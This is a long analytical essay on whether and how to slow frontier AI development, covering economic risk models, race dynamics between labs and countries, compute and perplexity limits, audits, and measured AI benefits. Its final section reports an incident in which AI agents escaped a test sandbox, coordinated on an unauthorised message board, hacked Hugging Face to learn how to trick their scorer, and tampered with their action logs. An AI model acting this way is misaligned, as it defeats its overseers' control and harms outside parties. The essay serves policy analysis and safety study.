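With growth of 10% and a yearly risk of 1%, *T* is 100 − 60 = 40 years. By then people would be consuming about 55 times as much, but the total risk of extinction over the 40 years would be 1 − exp(−0.4), or about one in three. If the yearly risk is 2%, the formula gives 50 − 60 = −10, so people should never start. Jones reports the same results and calls the two risks "completely made up".

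A difference of one percentage point in yearly risk changes the model's answer from an enormous gamble to total abstention, and experts' estimates of the risk differ by far more than that. Using the model to determine which answer is right would require a much better estimate of the risk than anyone has.

Log utility also makes people unusually willing to gamble, because it puts no limit on how much extra wealth can improve their lives. Economists often assume that money loses its value faster than that as people get richer. They measure this with a number for risk aversion, which is 1 for log utility. At 2 or more, well-being approaches a ceiling that no amount of wealth can raise. With a yearly risk of 1%, Jones then finds that:

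| Risk aversion | Years of using AI | Growth in consumption | Risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

In each case, people should not start if the yearly risk is above *g*/*u*, or about 1.7%. Greater risk aversion makes them stop sooner, but it doesn't change whether the first year is worth the risk.

### Longer lives and the case for gambling

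AI might also help people live longer. To include this, Jones uses a second model in which adopting AI carries a single, immediate risk of extinction. Without AI, 1% of people die each year and consumption grows by 2%. This table gives the largest risk that people should accept:

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
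|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When risk aversion is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, but halving the death rate justifies a risk of more than one in four. Someone who is already very rich gains little from more wealth but a great deal from another century of life. A lower death rate also directly offsets the risk of extinction, because both affect people's chance of being alive.

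The arguments for speed therefore aren't equally strong. Huang's point about countries being left behind and Zuckerberg's point about new businesses mostly concern income, and in these models extra income justifies little risk unless people have log utility. Zuckerberg's hope of curing all diseases is a much better reason, but AI built specifically for medicine might deliver some of those cures without superintelligence.

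Jones compares using AI with not using it, so his model is little help in deciding how fast to build it. He acknowledges that waiting may be best while safety work lowers the risk. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of people, though many would consider the risk of extinction worse.

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) estimates how much spending on safety is justified. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than the country's annual output per person. If the danger is spread over 20 years, spending about 5% of output a year to prevent it could be justified. In most of his scenarios it makes sense to spend at least 1%, even if one gives no weight to future generations.

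At the same value of life, a slowdown that costs each American $1,000 in lost income breaks even if it cuts their risk of death by $1,000/$10 million, or 0.01 percentage points. Making up for a year of preventable deaths takes a far larger cut, 0.7 points, so supporters of speed have a much stronger case when they talk about lives than about growth.

### Learning before use or through use

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models how fast businesses should adopt a new technology that may turn out to be harmful. In the model, society learns about the dangers over time and may not be able to undo the harm once the technology is widely used. They find that adoption should usually start slowly and then speed up. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster improvement is a reason to adopt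 it more slowly, because the damage would be greater if the dangers were discovered too late.

Acemoglu and Lensman find that businesses adopt the technology at the wrong pace when other people bear some of the damage. That counts against Huang's view that market forces are enough. A rule that treats every industry alike helps but generally doesn't fully correct the pace.

The economist Joshua Gans thinks the case for delaying AI depends on how people learn about its harms. *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) finds that adopting AI sooner generally makes sense if regulators discover harms only when people use it. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* gives misinformation and disruption to education as examples of harms that are hard to assess without real-world use.

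An example shows how both can be right. Suppose a new AI system would bring $10 billion of benefits in its first year if it is harmless, but there is a 20% chance that it will do $100 billion of lasting damage. Using it now gives an expected gain of $8 billion and an expected loss of $20 billion. If a year of laboratory tests would reveal whether it is harmful, waiting is better. But if people could stop the system quickly enough to limit the damage to $20 billion, the expected loss is $4 billion and using it now is better.

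Suppose people learn nothing from the laboratory tests. After a year of waiting, they would face the same choice. They could instead try the system at a hundredth of the scale, at an expected net cost of $0.12 billion, and learn whether it was safe for everyone else. Gans's argument is strongest in this case, which also supports Huang's view that engineers learn what goes wrong with a technology by using it.

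As with cars, though, the trial works only because its damage stays small. Gans's reasoning therefore fits most everyday harms, while Acemoglu and Lensman's fits harms that nobody could contain or reverse. Both models are also about using AI, so they offer little guidance on how fast companies should train more powerful AI systems.

### Whether speed shortens the dangerous period

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that faster technological progress could reduce existential risk. The world already has dangerous technologies, such as nuclear weapons, that could cause a catastrophe in any year until people find a way to make them safe. If the risk were 0.2% a year, faster progress that produced a solution in 50 years instead of 100 would cut the total risk from about 18% to about 9.5%.

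Growth may also make people more willing to pay for safety. A poor country may accept dirty air in return for factories, then clean it up once its people are rich. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think existential risk could rise and fall in the same way, so that faster growth would bring the safer period sooner. According to the abstract of a newer version, posted on Marginal Revolution in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high".

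But some danger comes from taking a new step, such as training a more capable model, rather than from living with existing models. A passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) explains that taking the same risky steps sooner doesn't change this danger unless haste makes the steps more dangerous. If developers train ten new models, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 10% whether they take five years or twenty. If rushing raises the risk to 2% per model, the total is about 18%. Advocates of pacing believe that haste is raising the risk in roughly this way.

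The best speed then depends on which danger is greater. Suppose it takes *T* years to reach safety, that existing technologies add a danger of *s* each year, and that haste adds *c*/*T* in total, so that taking twice as long halves it. The combined danger is

*sT* + *c*/*T*,

which is lowest when *T* = √(*c*/*s*). If haste would add 10 percentage points over a ten-year journey, *c* is 1. With an existing danger of 0.1% a year, the best journey takes about 32 years, but with an existing danger of 1% a year it takes only 10. All of these numbers are invented. Someone who thinks the world is already very dangerous should want to go faster, as long as AI would actually make it safer.

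The argument also works better for technology in general than for AI alone. In their 2024 paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider an acceleration across all fields, in which vaccines and other defences advance along with everything else. Accelerating only frontier AI could bring new dangers sooner without speeding up the defences, which is why Buterin wants to speed up the defences first. And greater wealth may not make countries safer if they are afraid of one another. In a 2019 forum discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter argued that the fear of being conquered can make countries spend money on dangerous technology no matter how rich they are.

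### The unknown value of safety research

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, presents one of the few models built specifically to study the pace of AI development. He considers a government that wants to cap the monthly risk of losing control of AI but won't accept a delay of more than a year, because a rival would catch up. He borrows his scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, AI developed at full speed takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to surpassing top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe during that time.

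In the policy he studies most closely, the lab spends a year using all of its computing power for safety research, then follows its original development schedule a year late. Because computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, the lab then needs only an eighth of its computing power for that schedule, instead of half, and puts the rest into safety. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

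That is a very good trade-off, but it depends on how much safety research achieves. The policy keeps the risk under the cap only if the research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes. If it is less than 57% as productive, no policy can meet both the cap and the deadline. Gan bases his assumption on the AI Futures Project's judgement that strict regulation would cut the chance of catastrophe to 40%, and he warns that "nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard."

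This policy puts most of the waiting at the beginning, when AI is less dangerous, while Bostrom would wait near the end, when researchers have more to study. Gan can recommend waiting early because, in his scenario, safety lessons from early models still protect people from later ones. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the lessons won't carry over to a superintelligence, a year spent on early models would achieve very little.

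### What anyone has measured

The models need numbers of very different quality:

| Number or assumption | Where it matters most | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| How many people die each year | The break-even; Bostrom's 2026 model | Good statistics |
| The value people put on their lives | Jones | Many estimates, but for small individual risks |
| How quickly extra money loses its value | Jones | Many estimates, which disagree |
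| How much longer AI would let people live | The break-even; Bostrom's 2026 model; Jones | Guesses and forecasts |
| The chance that AI kills everyone | Nearly all the models | Experts' estimates, which differ enormously |
| How much safety a year of work adds | The break-even; Bostrom's 2026 model; Gan | Nobody has measured it |
| Whether people can discover and reverse harm in time | Acemoglu and Lensman; Gans | Known for some everyday harms |
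| Whether haste makes each new model more dangerous | Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Nobody has measured it |

The list omits whether future generations count because no measurement could settle that question, but the answer can change the best length of delay from months to decades.

Researchers could test how much extra time improves safety, even though they can't run a trial to find the chance of extinction. They could give similar teams different amounts of time to make a model safe, then have outsiders test how often it still deceives people or evades its controls. If teams with six more months did hardly any better, the case for slowing development would be much weaker. A large improvement would strengthen it, though what the teams learned might still fail on a more capable model.

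## Competition between companies and countries: would a slowdown hold?

Most of the economic models treat humanity as a single decision-maker that can choose when to launch a superintelligence. In reality, several companies and at least two countries are competing, and each has to guess what the others will do. Supporters of speed argue that anyone who slows down lets someone less careful take the lead. This is a strong argument against slowing down alone for long, but a much weaker one against a slowdown that rivals join and can verify that others are following.

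### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal publication 2016) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

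A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that *n* teams know nothing about anyone's capability, even their own. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *se* to it, so it gains *εse*/*µ*. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the extra danger costs it *ε*/*n*. It stops cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives

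*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, and with *µ* and *e* both equal to 1, *s* is a half and so is the chance of disaster. With five teams the chance of disaster is 80%.

Armstrong and his co-authors also worked out what happens when teams know more. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when *µ* is 1:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
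|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Knowing rivals' capabilities raises the danger because a team that sees a rival close behind can't take many precautions without risking its lead. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it sets its safety at only Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. If it took more precautions, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own safety to overtake it.

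Adding more teams usually makes things worse too. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability, and skill matters much more than cutting corners. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

When enmity is at its maximum, as in the first two columns, it makes no difference whether teams know everyone's capability or only their own. When enmity is lower, knowing everyone's is safer, so the result about knowledge isn't a general argument for secrecy. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of perplexity in November while admitting that "it gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Whether such disclosures make the race more dangerous depends partly on how much the companies would dislike one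 another winning.

The percentages aren't forecasts. In the model, the teams choose their precautions once, they can't make agreements, and safety always slows them down, though in practice an AI that does what its users want is also a better product. The model is most useful for showing that reasonable people can end up taking risks that none of them likes.

### When two labs both race

A smaller example, with invented numbers, shows what an agreement would have to change. Two equally capable labs each value building superintelligence first and safely at 100, a rival doing so at 40, and a disaster at 0. The risk of disaster is 10% if both labs slow down, 20% if one races, and 30% if both race. A lab that races alone always finishes first, and otherwise each has an even chance. If both slow down, each lab's expected value is 0.9 × (100 + 40)/2 = 63.

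| Expected value for A, then for B | Lab B slows down | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A slows down | 63, 63 | 32, 80 |
| Lab A races | 80, 32 | 49, 49 |

Lab A does better by racing no matter what Lab B does. It gets 80 instead of 63 if Lab B slows down, and 49 instead of 32 if Lab B races. The same is true of Lab B, so both race and get 49, though both would prefer the 63 they would get if they both slowed down. This is the prisoner's dilemma that the staff letter and Axios described.

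A penalty of more than 17 for racing would make slowing down the better choice in every case. If inspectors caught only half the cheats, the penalty would have to be more than 34.

Inspection can deter cheating even without a penalty, if inspectors catch it early enough for the other lab to start racing too. A lab that cheats then gets 49 if it is caught and 80 if it isn't. On average, that is less than the 63 it gets by keeping to the slowdown if the chance of getting caught is above 17/31, or about 55%. This matters for agreements between countries, because no court can fine both the United States and China. But inspection alone only protects a slowdown that has already begun, because if both labs are racing, neither gains by slowing down first.

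The dilemma also disappears if the labs mind losing less. If each valued a rival's safe success at 80 instead of 40, slowing down would be slightly better whether the other slowed down (81 against 80) or raced (64 against 63).

Greater fear of disaster also helps. Suppose the original values still hold, except that the risk is 50% if one lab races and 60% if both do. If the other lab slows down, racing now brings only 50, compared with 63 for slowing down too. If the other lab races, racing is still better, at 28 compared with 20. Each lab would therefore slow down if it trusted the other to do the same, and they would need reassurance more than punishment. So it matters a good deal whether Chinese leaders think losing control of AI is a real danger.

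### What a lead can buy

The best argument against one developer slowing down alone is that its lead gives it only a fixed amount of extra time. Suppose a developer is *L* months ahead of a rival that works at the same speed, and then slows to a fraction *f* of that speed. The rival catches up after *L*/(1 − *f*) months. At full speed, the developer would have made the same progress in *L* fewer months, whatever the value of *f*. With a six-month lead, it can go at half speed for a year or stop for six months, and either way it gets six extra months.

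Amodei hopes for an extra year or two to work on alignment, but a developer with a lead of a few months can't get that much time by slowing down on its own. Once it has used up its lead, its rival determines how fast development proceeds. If the rival is less careful, the slowdown has allowed a few more months of safety work but put a less careful developer in the lead just before the most dangerous stage.

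The best reply is that a lead has value only if the leader uses some of it for safety. In the race model, when everyone's capability is public and enmity is at its maximum, the front-runner uses its whole lead for precautions. If it used none of it that way, it would be as dangerous as a front-runner with a rival right behind it. So someone who wants America to stay ahead for safety ought to say when it should use the lead. Saving it for later is a reasonable answer, and close to Bostrom's advice to go slowly only at the end. Zuckerberg, who wants each lab to choose its own speed, accepts that labs may sometimes use a longer lead to reduce risks.

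A six-month lead can also last longer than six months, because followers copy the leader. If half of a follower's speed comes from copying, it slows down when the leader does, and the lead lasts a year. Zuckerberg's observation that rivals copy innovations within months is a reason to worry about small delays, but also to expect that the others would slow somewhat if the leader did.

### How far behind China is

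Chinese developers are only months behind the leading American labs. Castillo and Chan (2026) report in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* that Chinese models are often cheaper to use than American ones and, by some measures, just as capable.

Nobody outside the labs can measure the gap exactly. American companies have models they haven't released, so comparing products on sale can understate their lead. A follower can also do well on public tests by training for them, without being as good at other work. If the lead is only a few months, even a small error in the estimate could mean that a long slowdown uses it up.

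Amodei wants both to slow down and to lengthen the US lead over China. In his September essay, he asked Washington to stop sales to China of powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). If the controls work, they slow China and give the United States more time, but they also give China a reason to see pacing as a hostile act. In the race model, a longer lead lowers the risk and greater enmity raises it, and chip controls increase both the lead and the enmity.

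Open-weight models make the problem harder. China's leader, Xi Jinping, has presented his country as a pioneer of open-source AI, according to Castillo and Chan. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall weights that other people have copied. Users can also train away a downloaded model's safeguards. When a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model, defenders have some time to prepare before it appears in an open one. If only the developers of closed models slowed down, defenders would have less time. Someone worried mainly about criminals has good reason to want open models included in any slowdown.

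### What Chinese officials said

The first official reactions to Amodei's essay were hostile. The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI as ‘Cold War’* (2026) reports that an editorial in the state-backed newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said its true agenda was "to attempt to curb China's AI development". The next day, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance.

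Guo also said that all parties should work together on AI. He and Global Times were attacking an essay that proposed both cooperation with China and restrictions on its chips. Castillo and Chan quote Amodei as saying that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", but it isn't surprising that officials reacted more to the chip restrictions.

Other Chinese statements were about the dangers of AI. The head of the Ministry of State Security called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. At the Washington summit in late September, Xi Jinping said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Castillo and Chan report that Xi has also called for an international framework for governing AI.

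These public statements are some evidence against the assumption that Beijing would race regardless of the risk. But they aren't a negotiating position, and there may be other motives behind them. Warnings about AI can also justify tighter political control at home, and China might want the United States to slow down while it catches up. A better test would be whether China would let foreign inspectors see how its largest data centres are used, and whether the United States would accept the same inspections.

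### The hotline and the White House Accord

The summit ended without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), but the US and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the subject "Super Intelligence", Trump's name for AI in general, not only for AI that outperforms the best humans. The two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

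A hotline could be very useful after an accident. If a swarm of American agents escaped and attacked Chinese networks, Beijing might mistake it for an act of war, and a phone call could prevent retaliation. But a hotline doesn't limit training, so it doesn't directly change the choice between racing and slowing down. It might help indirectly if regular contact reduced distrust.

A few days later, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) lists Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among the signers and mentions four layers of oversight. Meta signed even though Zuckerberg had rejected a coordinated slowdown two weeks earlier, so companies that disagree about speed can evidently agree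 to let outsiders check their work.

The accord creates no legally binding rules, according to Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (2026). Its audits could make it easier to catch a company breaking a promise, but the accord contains no promises about speed and no penalties. The White House was considering whether to give it legal force. That would help with careless safety work, but a company could pass every audit and still race to develop AI faster than its competitors.

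### Antitrust law

American companies that want to slow down together also face a legal problem. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and competitors who agree to delay better products may look like a cartel.

Good motives aren't a reliable defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from competitive bidding. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court did not accept public safety as a justification for restraining competition. A judge might think differently about AI that could cause a catastrophe. Few companies would want to take that risk, since people who lose money from an illegal agreement can sue for three times their losses.

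Some kinds of cooperation are legally safer. Companies can usually lobby together for a law that would slow all of them, and they can develop shared safety tests while each decides its own speed. Pachocki suggested that labs could each adopt "common limits" on their models, which *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes as something labs could do individually. Separate promises are easier to defend than a contract, although courts can sometimes infer a secret agreement from companies' behaviour.

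A federal law would avoid the problem and could impose the penalty that the payoff table shows is needed. Congress could therefore, in theory, solve the prisoner's dilemma among American companies fairly easily, but no legislature can do the same for the United States and China.

### What outsiders can verify

An agreement needs a limit that outsiders can measure, and computing power is the obvious candidate. A common proposal is to regulate models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or single steps of arithmetic. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a developer might achieve 40% of that in practice. Over 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds, reaching the threshold would take

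10²⁶ / (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 million) ≈ 32,000 chips.

Inspectors could find a site of that size quite easily. But in December 2026 Anthropic revealed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ operations. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the threshold would miss some capable models and that it had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic now recommends 10²⁵, which a developer could reach in 90 days with about 3,200 chips, and a secret project of that size would be much harder to find.

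Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, has different weaknesses. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later training that rewards a model for completing tasks. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same perplexity but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

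Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity, capability rose about 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier. If closed models behave the same way, such a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress, and developers might then put more effort into reinforcement learning. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that a developer could also cheat by building an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so it could pass the limit. They still think a limit on perplexity would be better than none.

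Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including tests of finished models, the models' ability to escape monitoring, and how much of the research AI is doing. Inspectors can't see most of this from outside a building. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes plans for embedded evaluators to check such figures and how the company divides its computing power between uses.

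Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a detailed way to do that last check. A company would log every job its chips run, classify each one as capabilities research or something else, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An independent auditor would verify them. The company could then slow down by moving chips from capabilities research to serving customers and safety work. In their example, capabilities research falls from 64% of the company's computing power to 19%, and serving customers rises from 19% to 51%.

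Pacing this way would cost a company much less than leaving its chips idle. But a company could rent computing power elsewhere or label capabilities research as safety work. Dean and Larsen concede that determined cheating could defeat their basic scheme, though they think extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. They estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They write that even this probably wouldn't be enough, so governments should use the year to negotiate a more durable agreement.

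Auditors also need permission to report what they find. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to the report, Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because the details could help other developers. One solution is for an evaluator whom all sides trust to report only whether each company has kept to the limit. That would give the parties the information they need to sustain an agreement without revealing research secrets or exactly who is ahead. However, an evaluator whom both Washington and Beijing would trust may be hard to find.

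### Compute overhang and better algorithms

Supporters of speed also object that if factories keep making chips during a pause while nobody is allowed to train larger models, computing power will build up, and developers could use all of it when the pause ends. This buildup is called a compute overhang. If the power available for training doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, the first model after a two-year pause could use 16 times as much as the last one before it. Developers would skip the models in between and lose the chance to learn from smaller failures.

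The objection is strongest against a pause that ends all at once. A regulator could instead raise the limit in steps, so that developers would still build the intermediate models, but later. Companies might also buy fewer chips if they couldn't train larger models, although they would still need many to serve their customers. Pacing has less of this problem than a pause because training continues.

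Kaplan attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, meaning more efficient ways to train models, and not just to more computing power. On this account, a stockpile of chips matters less than the objection assumes. But ideas can build up during a pause too. If researchers spent two years finding better methods that nobody could use in a large model, the jump afterwards might be even bigger.

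How many ideas would build up depends on whether researchers can find them without much computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45.

Cutting capabilities research from 64% of computing power to 19%, as in Dean and Larsen's example, would then reduce the speed of progress to (19/64)^0.45, or about 58% of what it was. Researchers would still have ideas but could test fewer of them. Some methods also work well only in large models. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an invented example of a method that improves efficiency by 10% in a small training run and fourfold in one 100,000 times larger. Researchers restricted to small runs might never discover its value. McCandlish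 also says computing power remains an important basis for research. So limits on it would probably slow the search for better algorithms, as long as they covered experiments as well as the final training run.

Better algorithms still make a long pause harder to enforce. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called Anthropic's figures "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power, and a commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier, so a pause couldn't last as long. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's statement covered only most of its released models, so the strongest ones may have needed more than 10²⁶ operations. He also estimated that methods new in 2026 roughly tripled what a developer could get from the same computing power. If that happened every year, a model that takes 32,000 chips today would take about 3,600 in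 two years. Inspectors would have to keep lowering their threshold, or governments would have to stop the new methods from spreading.

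## The record of AI in use: benefits, accidents and safety work

Even if inspectors could verify a slowdown, governments would have to decide whether it was worthwhile. Supporters of speed say that a slowdown would sacrifice large benefits and that safety work can keep up without one. AI has already brought benefits, but many of the best-measured ones come from specialised systems that slowing frontier development would hardly have affected. The evidence that safety work can keep up is weaker. In 2026 OpenAI repeatedly took weeks or months to discover what its own agents had done.

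### Measured benefits

In *AI in Science: Early Insights*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, or about a sixth of a 40-hour week. But people aren't good at estimating how long a task would have taken without help, and Google, which sells AI, was one of the organisations behind the survey. About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. AI seems to be helping many scientists think of ideas faster than they can test them.

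Hurricane forecasts are easier to judge, because they can soon be checked against what the storm did. Google DeepMind's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). That gives people an extra day to leave or board up their windows. Michael Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) compares the model with the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts during the 2026 season. By 6 September, the model's five-day forecasts of storms' paths were up to 30% better than the official ones, and its forecasts of their strength were about as good. The comparison covers only a few storms from part of one season, so the 30% could easily change.

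Over more than 270 million miles, Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo did the analysis itself, but a modest error in choosing the comparable drivers wouldn't remove a difference this large.

The most impressive results are in mathematics. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that in November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It was 17 million lines long, but it was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean community certified the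 proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

A slowdown at the frontier would have affected these benefits very differently:

| Benefit | How people measured it | Would slower frontier development have delayed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists' time | Scientists' own estimates | Partly, since many use general-purpose models |
| Hurricane forecasts | Comparison with the storms' actual paths | Hardly, since the model is specialised |
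| Fewer injury crashes | Comparison with human drivers | Hardly, since the driving system is specialised |
| Mathematical proofs | Line-by-line checks by computer | Yes |

The proofs are the clearest loss from a slowdown, though nobody's life depended on getting a proof about prime numbers a year or two sooner. Avoiding crashes, as Waymo's cars do, matters much more to the people who would have been in them. The main limits on that benefit now are how many cars Waymo can build and where regulators allow them to drive.

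### Institutions and the cost of delay

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) turn this observation into a general argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and AI to transform society, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how soon it does so. Two of them had called AI a "normal" technology in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They meant that AI resembled electricity or the internet, both of which changed the world, rather than a separate species.

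Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. AI may invent drugs much faster than anyone can test them on patients, because clinical trials take years. Superintelligence may therefore not cure nearly all diseases as quickly as some people expect. Kapoor and colleagues want to know whether regulators and researchers could make trials faster, for example by doing some of the testing in computer simulations.

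If they are right, slowing frontier AI development may do less harm than Andreessen and Zuckerberg suppose, but this depends on the kind of bottleneck. Suppose hospitals can test 100 new drugs a year and 300 are already waiting. If an AI model that would add 200 more arrives a year late, hospitals still test 100 drugs that year. Patients lose out only if the model's drugs would have been better than those already waiting. Now suppose nothing is waiting, and every drug goes into trials as soon as somebody invents it. Delaying the AI model by a year then delays each of its drugs by a year, however long the trials take.

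Delaying frontier AI therefore loses little benefit when there is already a queue of ideas to test, not simply because trials are slow. The growing backlogs in the scientists' survey suggest that some fields of science have such a queue. A better model could still shorten it by picking out the most promising ideas, and if governments sped up trials, each month of delay would lose more benefit.

Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time", but they would rather strengthen society's defences, which they consider the most neglected way to reduce the risks. They complain that many of the industry's critics focus on slowing AI's capabilities, as if that were the only way to protect people. They also criticise people who want to preserve the status quo for its own sake, and give resistance to self-driving cars as an example.

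Their argument applies less well to harm than to benefits. A new drug needs a regulator's approval before anyone can take it, but a criminal or a rogue agent can launch a cyberattack without any. If institutions delay AI's benefits more than its dangers, the first effects of a sudden jump in capability could be mostly bad.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, hundreds of AI agents got out of the environment that was supposed to isolate them. Without being told to, they broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and datasets.

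The damage was small. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face, and the incident didn't affect OpenAI's products or customer data. The company still called the incident a "warning shot".

OpenAI asked the evaluation group METR and another AI safety organisation, Redwood Research, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days. They mostly studied one week in July, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

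Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, summarises the investigators' findings. About 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents had already found a way to produce answers to their test without solving the problems. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers as genuine. News reports had said instead that they were looking for the test answers. The agents also tampered with the records of their actions.

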